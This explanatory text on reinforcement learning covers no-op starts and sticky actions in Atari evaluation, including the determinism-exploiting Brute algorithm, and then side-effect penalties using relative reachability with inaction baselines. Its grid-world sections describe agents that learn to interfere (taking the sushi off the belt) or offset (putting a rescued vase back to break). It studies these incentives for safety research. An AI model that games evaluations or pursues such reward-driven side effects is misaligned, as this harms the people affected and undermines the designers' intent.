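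The corridor shows how delay can reduce the return. Suppose the robot starts in cell 1, γ is 0.9, and the robot always chooses "right". It needs three steps to choose each move, so its choices take effect on steps 3, 6, 9 and 12. It performs no-ops until the first choice takes effect.

| Floor | No delay | Delay, no-op in the gaps | Delay, last action repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 0.729 | 0.314 | 0.590 |
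| Belt | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.810 |

On the still floor, the robot arrives on step 12 instead of step 4 under the no-op rule and loses more than half its return. If it repeats its last action instead, it arrives on step 6. On the belt, the delay adds only one step under either rule, because the belt carries the robot most of the way.

Repeating "right" works here because the best move never changes. If the robot had to stop in cell 3 to let a cart pass, repeating "right" would drive it into the cart. The no-op would be safer on the still floor, but on the belt neither rule would stop the robot, because only "left" holds it in place.

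## Random no-op starts in Atari evaluation

With no-op starts, each test game begins with a random number of no-ops. Experimenters who use them assume that no-ops are a neutral way to vary a test, but whether they are depends on what happens in the game during the no-ops.

### How an agent can memorise a game

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, according to Machado and colleagues, and many games relied on the player for variety. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) explain in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* that variation in people's response times made each run different, and that some games used this timing to seed their random-number generators. This variety disappears when a program presses the same button on the same frame in every run, as it can.

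Resetting an emulator can leave different values in its timers and memory, so the ALE includes code that starts every episode from the same state. In almost all games, the state and the action determine what happens next, so an agent that repeats a sequence of actions gets the same game and score every time.

Such an agent can succeed without looking at the screen. A policy is open-loop if it plays a fixed list of actions and closed-loop if it responds to what it observes. If an enemy always arrives 200 frames into the game, an open-loop policy can dodge it by always moving at frame 190. The score alone doesn't show whether a policy is open-loop or closed-loop.

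Some of Machado's co-authors wrote an algorithm called the Brute to exploit this. It keeps a tree of every history it has seen, where a history is the sequence of actions and observations since the episode began. Each episode has three stages:

1. The Brute follows the branch with the highest known score and, on rare occasions, takes a random action instead.
2. If that leads to a new history, no action there has a known value, so the Brute picks actions at random until the episode ends.
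3. It then works back from the last step to the first and updates the value of each action it took.

The update is

q̂(h, a) = r + γ × (the largest q̂(h′, b) over all actions b)

Here h is the history, a is the action, r is the reward that followed and h′ is the resulting longer history. Untried actions have the value −∞, and γ is 1 in the experiments. In a deterministic game, one attempt shows exactly what an action leads to, so q̂ never exceeds a score the Brute can repeat.

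Suppose the first episode earns 50 points. In the second, the Brute repeats the same actions until decision 700, when it takes a different action at random. It plays randomly from there and finishes with 80 points. The third episode then starts by repeating the 80-point sequence. If the second episode had earned only 30 points, the third would have started by repeating the 50-point sequence instead.

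The Brute can't explore the whole tree, because 18 actions and 3,600 decisions in a five-minute episode allow 18³⁶⁰⁰ sequences, a number with about 4,500 digits. It therefore stays close to the best path and deviates less often from histories it has visited more. Machado and colleagues give the probability of a random action in their experiments as 0.005 / log(n + 2) after n visits. With a natural logarithm, that is about 0.1 per cent after 100 visits, or one random action in roughly 900 decisions.

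Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN on five games for 50 million frames each. In *Asterix*, the Brute averaged 6,909 points over its last 100 episodes and DQN averaged 3,501. The Brute also won in *Space Invaders*, by 1,432 to 673, but lost in the other three games. Its clearest loss was in *Freeway*, where it scored 1.1 against DQN's 32.2, probably because random play rarely gets the player's chicken across the busy road. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

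### Up to 30 no-ops

Mnih and colleagues, the researchers who built DQN, introduced no-op starts in 2015. Lecture slides from Charles University list a maximum of 30 no-ops among DQN's settings, and Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, use the same maximum. A test works like this:

1. The ALE resets the game to its fixed starting state.
2. The test program draws a whole number n from 0 to 30, each with the same probability.
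3. It sends n no-ops, during which the agent has no say.
4. The agent takes over and plays until the game ends or reaches a time limit, which is 30 minutes in Hessel and colleagues' tests.
5. The program repeats these steps many times and averages the scores.

This disrupts the open-loop player who moves at frame 190. If n is 17 and each no-op lasts one frame, the enemy arrives after the agent has played for only 183 frames, so the memorised move comes seven frames late.

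But n has only 31 possible values, so an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation can play at most 31 different games. In 100 test episodes it would play about 30 of them, most more than once, so further episodes would add almost nothing. One game for each value of n is enough to calculate its exact expected score.

Giacobbe and Kroening used this to check whether trained agents ever break simple rules, such as not letting the gun overheat in *Assault*. They followed each agent from 30 starting states, reached by 0 to 29 no-ops, which covered every game the agent could play from those starts. They checked 43 rules for 7 agents, and the agent always obeyed the rule in only 72 of the 301 combinations.

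In most combinations, the agent obeyed the rule either from all 30 starting states or from none. Giacobbe and Kroening conclude that their rules are insensitive to random variation. The result also suggests that no-op starts often don't vary a game enough to change what an agent gets right or wrong.

Many of the agents that researchers test occasionally act at random. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), which introduces a set of reference programs, lists the published settings for several successors of DQN, some of which take a random action with probability 0.001 during tests. A 30-minute game with a frame skip of four has 27,000 decisions, so it contains about 27 random ones. Two long games are very unlikely to be identical, even from the same start. Most of that variety comes from the agent's random actions, not from the no-ops. Until the first random action, which comes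 after a little more than a minute on average, the game still follows one of the 31 sequences that the no-op starts allow.

Hessel and colleagues also used no-op starts in training. If every training episode lasted five minutes, 200 million frames would contain about 11,000 episodes, or about 360 from each start. The agent would then have practised every start used in the test.

### Half a second or two seconds

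The length of the wait depends on whether frame skip applies to the initial no-ops. The table uses the games' normal speed of 60 frames per second.

| Frames per no-op | 30 no-ops last | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no frame skip) | 0.5 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| 4 | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| 5 | 2.5 seconds | 1.25 seconds |

Hessel and colleagues write that each action the agent selects lasts four frames. The agent doesn't select the initial no-ops, so it's unclear from their description how long these last.

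In software, the length of each no-op depends on the order of the wrappers. EnvPool is a library that runs many environments in parallel. Its *Atari* documentation lists random no-ops before frame skip, the same order as in OpenAI's older Baselines code, so each no-op presumably lasts one frame. With a frame skip of four, applying frame skip first would make each no-op last four frames.

The two versions also produce different starting states. Without frame skip, the agent takes over after 0 to 30 frames. With a frame skip of four, it takes over after 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 120 frames. Only eight of the 31 starts are the same, so two papers that both report "up to 30 no-ops" may have tested their agents from mostly different starting states.

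### What the wait changes

Machado and colleagues criticize no-op starts because their effect varies between games, the environment is still deterministic after the start, and methods like the Brute still perform well.

Their example of the first is *Freeway*, where they report that initial no-ops have no effect, without giving a reason. Games that freeze until the player presses a button raise a similar problem, since the agent sees the same picture whatever n is. The wait could still matter because initial no-ops can also seed a game's random numbers, as Giacobbe and Kroening note. But unless a frozen game keeps a hidden count of the passing frames, all 31 starts are the same state.

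No-op starts vary the test by letting the game run without the player, so they work only where the game state changes during the no-ops. How much it changes depends on the game. In *Boxing*, the opponent scores against a player who stands still, so the agent may even lose points before it makes its first decision.

The Brute handles no-op starts by learning more sequences. If the first screen identifies the start, it can grow a separate branch of its tree for each of the 31 starts, and within each branch the game is as predictable as before. Each branch gets less training, however, because 50 million frames allow only about 2,800 five-minute episodes, or 90 per start. If several starts look alike, the Brute can't distinguish them until the screens diverge, so its early actions have to suit all of them.

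No-op starts expose agents that have learned only one sequence of actions. Machado and colleagues reproduce a 2015 experiment in which Hausknecht and Stone evolved neural networks to play 61 games. Agents that had memorised their games did much worse under several mild kinds of randomness, including random initial no-ops. Agents trained with some randomness were more robust but scored lower when the game was deterministic. Machado and colleagues accept that initial no-ops prevent "the simplest form of open-loop control".

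### Starting from human play

Evaluators can also vary the starting state without no-ops by using human starts, which are states taken from a person's play. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a version of DQN with 100 copies of the game running in parallel. According to Machado and colleagues, they tested it from human starts sampled at random. The agent takes over in a situation that it might never have reached by itself.

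Hessel and colleagues tested Rainbow with both no-op starts and human starts and compared the results with those of earlier agents. Their human starts come from the early part of expert games. The table gives median scores over 57 games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the average score of a human expert. The world-record scale in Toromanoff and colleagues' tests is much harder. The agents listed between DQN and Rainbow each add one or more improvements to DQN.

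| Agent | No-op starts | Human starts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79 | 68 | −14% |
| Double DQN | 117 | 110 | −6% |
| Prioritized Double DQN | 140 | 128 | −9% |
| Dueling Double DQN | 151 | 117 | −23% |
| Noisy DQN | 118 | 102 | −14% |
| Distributional DQN | 164 | 125 | −24% |
| Rainbow | 223 | 153 | −31% |

Every agent scores lower from human starts, and Rainbow, the best agent, loses the most. Prioritized Double DQN ranks fourth of the seven with no-op starts but second with human starts, so the best single improvement depends on the test.

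Hessel and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of how far an agent has overfitted to its own trajectories, and so plays well only in situations it usually gets itself into. That is plausible, but the difference may have other causes. An agent that takes over late has fewer points left to win. Machado and colleagues give the example of *Pong*, where a full game offers 21 points. Some of the difference may also arise because some of the figures come from other teams' papers.

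Machado and colleagues also object that the game is still deterministic after a human start, so a method like the Brute can learn a sequence of actions for each one. Their other objection is that somebody has to choose the starting states, and it may be hard to find states that are meaningful and free of the researcher's bias. With no-op starts, the experimenter chooses only the maximum number of no-ops and how long each one lasts.

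### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues recommend adding randomness throughout the game. At every frame, the emulator repeats the action it executed last with probability ς, and otherwise executes the action that the agent has chosen:

executed action = the agent's choice, with probability 1 − ς

executed action = the last executed action, with probability ς

They call this sticky actions and use ς = 0.25. The Farama Foundation says this was the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no delay in the controls.

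They had three aims for the design. The executed action should depend only on the agent's choice and the last executed action. The games should be no harder for agents that don't rely on determinism. And the method should need no changes inside the Stella emulator. They then repeated the five-game comparison:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
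| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In *Asterix*, the Brute lost 96 per cent of its score and DQN lost 11 per cent. DQN's loss is smaller than the standard deviation across its five deterministic runs, so it may be due to chance.

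The Brute collapses because it almost never returns to a history it has stored. Whenever an agent changes its action, the new action has a 25 per cent chance of taking effect late. The probability that ten consecutive changes take effect on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent, and for 100 changes it is about 3 in ten trillion. Under no-op starts, by contrast, the Brute would return to each of the 31 starts repeatedly.

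Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute suffered substantially. But their third method, which learns from hand-designed features of the screen without a deep network, also lost some of its score in all five games. In *Space Invaders* its score fell from 723 to 583, more than the variation between its 24 runs would explain, so either the method relied on determinism to some extent or sticky actions made the game harder.

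Castro and colleagues saw larger effects. They compared the published settings of four agents with their own defaults, which include sticky actions. In *Seaquest*, C51 led by a wide margin under the published settings, but IQN led under the defaults. In *Space Invaders*, the order stayed the same. They attribute the lower scores under their defaults mostly to sticky actions, although the defaults also differ in other ways, such as not ending an episode when the agent loses a life.

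Machado and colleagues considered other ways to add randomness during play. Occasionally replacing the agent's action with a random one can ruin a careful sequence of moves. If each action lasts a random number of frames, the agent can't react until the action ends, but its next action takes effect immediately, which gives it perfect reaction time. Letting the game keep running while the agent computes makes results depend on the hardware.

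### When the emulator overrides a no-op

With sticky actions, the emulator may not execute a no-op when the agent sends it. Suppose the agent has been sending "right" and now sends a no-op, with a frame skip of four and ς = 0.25. The emulator still executes "right" on the first frame with probability 0.25, and on both of the first two frames with probability 0.25² = 0.0625. Once it executes the no-op, any later repeat is of the no-op, so "right" cannot return on the remaining frames.

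The old action therefore continues for exactly k frames with probability ς^k (1 − ς) for k from 0 to 3, and for all four frames with probability ς⁴.

| Stale frames | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 18.75% |
| 2 | 4.69% |
| 3 | 1.17% |
| 4 (no-op fully overridden) | 0.39% |

The average number of stale frames is

0.25 + 0.25² + 0.25³ + 0.25⁴ = 0.33

(Machado and colleagues print the probability of k repeats as (1 − ς)^k ς, which seems to swap the two factors. With ς = 0.25, it would give a new action only a 25 per cent chance of taking effect at once, and their own rule gives 75 per cent.)

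With a frame skip of four, a no-op that follows a different action begins a third of a frame late on average, and the emulator overrides one in 256 entirely. Without frame skip, it would override a quarter of them. With the frame skip of five that Machado and colleagues used, it overrides about one in a thousand.

With sticky actions, the agent can choose a no-op while the console receives a different input. If the last executed action was "right", the console may keep receiving "right" for one or more frames, as if the player had let go of the stick and it had been slow to return to the centre. The no-op's result therefore also depends on the last action the emulator executed, which the game's own state doesn't contain. Two identical moments in a game can lead to different next states after the same no-op, unless the state includes that action.

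Sticky actions have no effect on an agent that keeps choosing the same action, because the repeated action is the one it chose anyway. An agent that holds "up" for a whole game plays the same game every time once its first "up" has taken effect. No-op starts can vary that agent's games, at least where the game moves during the wait. The two methods cover different cases, so an experimenter can use both.

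### Stopping at the edge in Q*bert

In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by hopping over the edge. An agent hopping towards the edge has to switch to the no-op before it lands on the last cube, or it will hop off the pyramid.

With sticky actions, a no-op nearly always stops the character in time if the agent sends it early enough. The chance that the emulator is still repeating the old direction falls by a factor of four with each frame. It is 25 per cent if the character lands on the first frame of the no-op, 6 per cent on the second, and 0.4 per cent on the fourth. An agent that already stands at the edge and keeps sending no-ops is safe, because the emulator can only repeat a no-op.

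Machado and colleagues contrast this with random delays, where each action takes effect after a random wait. The emulator continues the previous action until the delay ends, even if the agent has switched to the no-op. The agent can't cancel a hop during the delay, so it is more likely to fall. Random action noise is worse in another way, since it can replace the no-op with a hop over the edge when the agent is standing still.

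Machado and colleagues mention that an agent can exploit bugs in *Q\*bert* with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. No-op starts leave the agent in full control afterwards, so an agent that has worked out the timing for each start can still use the bug, whereas sticky actions disturb the timing.

### Current defaults

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) call the no-op method "now deprecated" and exclude agents tested only that way from their list of the best previous results. The exclusion matters in *Pitfall*, where some algorithms had scored points without sticky actions but the best previous score with them was 0.

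Ecoffet and colleagues' program, Go-Explore, relies on determinism during training but not during testing. It saves emulator states, returns to promising ones and explores from there with random actions, keeping the best sequence of actions. This phase alone found sequences that beat the average human in all 55 games they tried. Go-Explore then trains a neural network on those sequences, with sticky actions switched on, until the network can play without relying on exact repetition. The trained networks averaged more points than the sequences in the exploration game *Montezuma's Revenge* (43,791 against 24,758) but fewer in *Gravitar* (7,588 against 13,385).

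Toromanoff and colleagues object to using different conditions for training and testing, because an agent in the real world would face the same randomness in both. Their protocol uses sticky actions throughout and starts every episode from the same state, without random no-ops.

Software defaults still differ. In mid-2026, the Farama Foundation's documentation for the ALE listed sticky actions as on by default, with ς = 0.25, as they have been since version 0.5.0. It strongly encouraged researchers to keep and report that setting. EnvPool's documentation from the same period listed defaults of up to 30 initial no-ops, a repeat probability of 0, and the "fire reset" wrapper switched on.

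EnvPool's "Breakout-v5" and the ALE's "ALE/Breakout-v5" have similar names but different default settings. EnvPool's documentation notes that its settings follow an older version, whose name ends in "NoFrameSkip-v4". By default, a no-op always reaches the console in EnvPool but sometimes doesn't in the ALE. A researcher who trains an agent in one library and compares it with scores from the other, without changing the defaults, could easily miss this difference.

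## Relative reachability and the choice of inaction baseline

In research on side effects, the no-op is part of the reward, so how the designer defines doing nothing can change what the agent learns to do. No-ops in an Atari test affect only the moment at which the agent takes over.

### The penalised reward

Lindner and colleagues divide the designer's intended reward into one part for the task and another for the rest of the environment, such as a vase in the path of a robot moving a box. A penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for the second part, since people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves.

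Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at every step:

r − β d(s; b)

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state, b is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The formula resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's u − μR, but it applies to each step separately.

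Krakovna and colleagues prefer penalizing irreversible changes to banning them because some tasks require them, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs. Suppose a kitchen robot receives a reward of 50 for making an omelette and can save 2 points by taking a shortcut that breaks a vase. If breaking the eggs and breaking the vase each incurs a penalty of 0.5β, the robot makes the omelette and spares the vase for any β between 4 and 100.

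The range of useful weights can be much narrower. If the short cut saved 40 points, β would have to lie between 80 and 100. A designer who started at 300 and kept halving β would go from 150, where the robot refuses to cook, to 75, where it cooks and breaks the vase. Lindner and colleagues warn about such jumps. Naiff and Goel add that people may not notice when they have left the safe range, because an agent may foresee long-term effects that people don't.

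### Three baseline states

The three common choices of b, two of which use the inaction function I(s), are:

- Starting-state baseline: b is s₀, the state in which the episode began.
- Inaction baseline: b is the result of applying I to s₀ once for every step since the start.
- Stepwise inaction baseline: b is I(p), where p is the state just before the agent's last action.

For the robot that walks left three times on the moving belt and ends up in cell 2, these baselines are cell 1, cell 4 and cell 3.

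The starting-state baseline is the easiest to obtain. It doesn't involve the no-op, so the designer only has to record one state, while the other two baselines require predicting what no-ops would lead to. Some methods for safe training use this baseline by having the agent learn a second policy that returns it to where it began.

The baselines also differ in how long the penalty for a change lasts. The starting state and the inaction baseline don't depend on the agent's actions, so the agent is penalized at every step until it removes the difference between s and b. The stepwise baseline restarts at each step from the agent's latest state, so the agent is penalized only on the step when it makes a change, and the change is part of the baseline from then on.

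### How many states the agent can still reach

The penalty also needs a measure of deviation, d. Krakovna and colleagues object to using a distance, such as the number of cells between an object's current position and its position in the baseline, because a distance is symmetric. The agent would receive the same penalty for saving a vase that would have fallen as for breaking one that would have stayed intact.

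They use reachability instead. The reachability of state x from state s is

R(s; x) = the largest E[γ^N] over all policies, where N is the number of steps from s to x

The reachability is 0 if the agent can't get from s to x, because N is then infinite, and 1 if s and x are the same state. On the still floor, with γ = 0.9, the reachability of cell 5 from cell 1 is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. In the undiscounted version, γ = 1, so the number of steps doesn't matter, and in a deterministic world the reachability is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 otherwise.

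The simplest penalty based on reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability, is 1 − R(s; b). It measures how hard it is to get from the current state s back to the baseline state b. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent can't return, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking the others.

Relative reachability compares how easily the agent could get to every state, not just to b:

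d(s; b) = (1/n) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0), where the sum runs over all n states x

Each state adds to the penalty only if it is harder to reach from s than from b. (The first version of the paper added up these losses without dividing by n. The later version, which introduced the stepwise variant, takes the average.)

Suppose a world has ten states and γ = 1. The agent could reach eight of them from the baseline, but only five of those eight from its current state. The reachability of three states has fallen from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 3/10 = 0.3. If a fire would have cut off those three states anyway, the agent could reach only the same five from the baseline, and the penalty would be 0, even though the agent's actions and current state are the same.

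With γ below 1, relative reachability also penalizes delays. If a state is one step from the baseline and two steps from the current state, then with γ = 0.99 it adds (0.99 − 0.9801)/10, or about 0.001, to the penalty. The discounted version therefore penalizes reversible changes, which the undiscounted version ignores.

An example from Krakovna and colleagues has two vases and four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The baseline is the state with both intact, and γ is 1.

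| Current state | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Both vases intact | 0 | 0 |
| First vase broken | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both vases broken | 1 | 0.75 |

Breaking the first vase makes two states unreachable, the one with both vases intact and the one with only the second broken. Breaking the second vase as well makes a third state unreachable, so after breaking the first, the agent still has a reason to avoid breaking the second.

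If a vase would have broken anyway, its loss adds no penalty. If the second vase would have broken by itself, but the agent saves it and breaks the first, the penalty is 0.25, because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only the second is broken. A penalty on lost empowerment could miss this swap, since the agent has as many options as before. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, which may leave its empowerment the same even though the sushi is gone.

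Reachability is a limited measure because it depends on what the agent can do. Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful enough agent can make large changes and still keep its ability to reach its goals. Under the undiscounted version, a robot that could rebuild any vase perfectly would receive no penalty for breaking one, even if the owner had to live with the pieces until the robot rebuilt it.

The exact calculation is also impractical outside small worlds because it requires the reachability of every state from every other, which is a trillion pairs for a world with a million states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states. They also define a variant for large worlds in which the agent gets partial credit for reaching a state similar to x. The credit is e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between that state and x, so an exact match earns 1. The designer has to choose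 how to measure that distance.

### How the experiments worked

Both versions of the paper test the penalties in grid worlds with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects an entry after each step. The first version used only the starting-state and inaction baselines. It compared undiscounted relative reachability with a distance between positions and a penalty for being far from the starting state. Only relative reachability led to the desired behaviour in every world.

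The later version adds conditions for the stepwise baseline and for attainable utility, a measure based on the agent's ability to pursue other goals. It also compares the formula above, which counts only losses of reachability, with an "absolute" version that also counts gains.

Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It began by acting entirely at random, explored less and less over the first 9,000 episodes and stopped exploring for the last 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues scored the last 100 episodes with a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures how well it did what the designer wanted. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour that the environment was built to reveal, and averaged them over 20 runs with different random seeds.

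For each penalty and world, they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest performance. Outside an experiment, a designer couldn't choose β this way, because the performance function contains the preferences that the reward leaves out. The high scores are therefore best cases, but the scores of 0 are stronger evidence because none of the eight values did better.

Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to give the agents the outcomes of no-ops for the inaction and stepwise baselines, and left learning those outcomes to future work.

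The table gives the scores for discounted relative reachability that counts only losses. "High" means that they report good performance without giving a figure.

| World | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

In Sushi and Vase, the wrong baseline made the agent behave worse than it did with no penalty.

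### Sushi, and the incentive to interfere

In Sushi, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal, which has nothing to do with the dish that the belt carries to the human. Without a penalty, the agent usually leaves the dish alone but sometimes takes it off the belt, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward.

The two-state example, in which the dish is either uneaten or eaten, shows why the starting-state baseline fails. Once the human has eaten, one of the two states is unreachable, so the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 at every step. If the agent takes the dish away before the human eats, it receives no penalty. The baseline therefore gives the agent an incentive to interfere, as the future-task reward does.

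Under the inaction baseline, the human eats the dish, so the baseline state becomes "eaten" and the agent receives no penalty for letting this happen. The agent also receives no penalty for taking the dish away, because "uneaten" gives it more options than "eaten". The absolute version counts the extra option as a deviation, so the agent would receive a penalty of 0.5 for interfering.

Plain unreachability avoided interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only by accident. In the grid world, the agent can't get back to the exact starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1. The agent can't reduce this penalty by touching the sushi, so it has no reason to interfere. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this research on DeepMind's safety blog, describes the constant penalty as equivalent to a penalty for moving.

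### Vase, and the incentive to offset

In Vase, an intact vase is on a belt and will break when it falls off the end. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. (The later study of the future-task reward used a different world with the same name.)

With discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline, the agent takes the vase off the belt, collects the 50 points and puts the vase back. The vase is broken in the baseline because nobody rescued it, so an intact vase is a deviation, and breaking it removes the deviation. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and all their penalties with the stepwise baseline avoided it. Once the vase is on the floor, a no-op leaves it there, so putting it back on the belt brings the agent no closer to the stepwise baseline.

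Whether the inaction baseline leads to offsetting depends on the deviation measure. A version with three states shows this. The vase is on the belt, safe on the floor, or broken. If the agent does nothing, a vase on the belt breaks after one step. Once the baseline vase has broken, an agent with a safe vase could reach the same state in two steps, by putting the vase on the belt and waiting. The table gives the penalty per step for keeping the vase safe, with γ = 0.99 where discounting applies.

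| Deviation measure | Penalty per step while the vase is safe | Did agents offset in the experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | 0.020 | Yes |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | 0 | No |
| Relative reachability, losses only, discounted | 0.007 | Yes |
| Relative reachability, losses only, undiscounted | 0 | No |
| Relative reachability, absolute, discounted | 0.67 | Yes |
| Relative reachability, absolute, undiscounted | 0.67 | Yes |

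The simplified calculation gives a positive penalty in exactly the cases where the agents offset. Even a penalty of 0.007 per step is enough to cause offsetting, because the agent has already collected its reward and loses nothing by putting the vase back.

The first version of the paper argued that counting only losses could help avoid offsetting, and it tested undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline. That combination also did well in the later experiments. The new finding was that discounting brings offsetting back.

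### Box, and the size of the damage

In the Box environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each move. The shortest path leaves the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer path leaves it where the agent can still move it.

Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline. Both paths make the exact starting state unreachable, so they receive the same penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one. The relative reachability penalty is lower for the longer path, because the shorter path leaves the box in a corner, which makes many more states unreachable. Relative reachability came close to the best possible score with every baseline.

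In Box, only the agent moves anything, so the starting state and the inaction baseline are identical. Box therefore tests the deviation measure but not the choice of baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues built each of the three tiny worlds to show one problem. The worlds show that the incentives exist and that an ordinary learning algorithm finds them, but not how often they would arise in practice. The no-op is also clear in these worlds, since an agent that takes it stands still. The experiments compare different assumptions about when the agent stopped acting, but do not test what happens when designers disagree about which action is the no-op.

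### Effects that come later

The stepwise baseline did well in all three worlds, but in its simplest form it misses delayed effects. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), Victoria Krakovna, the first author of the relative reachability papers, gives the example of a vase that an agent drops from a high-rise building. The vase would break even if the agent took a no-op on the step just before it lands, so the breakage doesn't count as a deviation from the baseline.

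Relative reachability would already detect this drop, because no policy could bring the vase back to the agent's hand. But it can miss damage that the agent could still prevent but doesn't. Suppose a robot moves a vase from the floor to a belt, two steps from the edge. The robot can take the vase off the belt until it falls. There are four states: floor, two steps from the edge, one step from the edge, and broken. With γ = 1, the robot can reach all four from each of the first three, but from "broken" it can reach only "broken".

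When the robot puts the vase on the belt, it loses no options, so the penalty is 0. If it then does nothing, each new state is the same as its baseline, so the penalty stays at 0 even when the vase breaks.

Inaction rollouts repair this by also comparing later steps, with the same weights as in the example of the spilled coffee. Averaging the reachability of x over the rollout gives

R*(s; x) = (1 − γ) [R(s; x) + γ R(I(s); x) + γ² R(I(I(s)); x) + …]

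The penalty then uses R* in place of R. Nobody has to simulate the whole future for every step, because the sum satisfies a recursion:

R*(s; x) = (1 − γ) R(s; x) + γ R*(I(s); x)

(The paper prints the recursion with 1 − γ multiplying both terms, which doesn't agree with its own definition of the average.)

To apply it to the belt, let x be "floor", keep the undiscounted R, and let γ = 0.99 be the weight on later steps. Working backwards from the broken vase gives

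R*(broken; floor) = 0

R*(one step from the edge; floor) = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01

R*(two steps from the edge; floor) = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199

If the robot had left the vase on the floor, R* would be 1. The loss is therefore 0.9801 for "floor" and for each of the two states on the belt. "Broken" remains reachable in every case, so it adds nothing. The penalty is 3 × 0.9801/4 = 0.735.

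| Robot's action | Vase afterwards | Vase if the robot had taken a no-op | Penalty, no rollouts | Penalty, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the vase on the belt | Two steps from the edge | On the floor | 0 | 0.735 |
| Then waits | One step from the edge | One step from the edge | 0 | 0 |
| Or takes the vase off again | On the floor | One step from the edge | 0 | 0 |

Like any repeated use of I(s), the recursion assumes a deterministic environment. The rollouts also rely entirely on the no-op remaining a sensible default for a long time, which is why they handle the winding road so poorly.

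A comment in the online discussion *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* suggests that rollouts narrow the difference between the two inaction baselines. If an agent builds a second machine to act for it, the rollouts compare a future that contains the machine with one that doesn't. The comparison in effect becomes an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the machine, so results about the inaction baseline apply from then on.

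### Wanted and unwanted undoing

In the last table, the robot is penalized 0.735 for putting the vase on the belt, whether it then waits or takes the vase off again. It is penalized in advance for a breakage that it could still prevent, and preventing the breakage does not reduce the penalty. (Under the absolute version, it would be penalized a second time, because the rescue is another deviation from the stepwise baseline.) Vika considers this a fundamental problem and gives two examples.

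In the first, the agent's task is to go to a shop, so it has to open the front door. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes an open door, so the agent has no incentive to close it on the way out. Lindner and colleagues describe a version in which the wind blows in and knocks over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, even if it closes the door a moment later.

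In the second example, an agent drives along a straight road towards its destination, and a pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed, so a no-op carries it forward. The rollout after the first acceleration includes the collision, so the agent is penalized at that point. When the car reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and adds no penalty, while stopping would probably add one. Under the inaction baseline, the car never left and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent can avoid the penalty by stopping.

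Stopping at the light, closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are all offsetting, because in each case the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action.

| Effect of the agent's action | Should the agent undo it? | Does undoing it lower the penalty under the inaction baseline? | And under the stepwise baseline with rollouts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase taken off the belt, as the task requires | No | Yes | No |
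| Front door left open | Yes | Yes | No |
| Car moving towards a red light | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two columns don't vary with the second because neither baseline contains information about the task. In Lindner and colleagues' terms, undoing an effect is unwanted if the effect is a consequence of the completed task, such as an intact vase, and wanted if it was only a means to completing the task, such as an open door.

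The "yes" for the vase has one exception. Undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses gives no incentive to put the vase back, even with the inaction baseline. In a deterministic world, any state the agent can reach after undoing something was already reachable before, so undoing can't lower this penalty. The agent would still close the door, because otherwise the wind would break a vase and make some states unreachable. With this measure, the inaction baseline therefore handles all three cases correctly. The disadvantage is that the agent receives no penalty for changes it could reverse, so a robot could leave the contents of every drawer in the house on the floor, as long as it could put everything back.

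### Proposed repairs

Vika proposes keeping the inaction baseline, allowing offsetting, and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. The designer would reward every state in which the task is complete, not just the moment of completion. In Vase, the agent would earn 1 at every step while the vase is intact.

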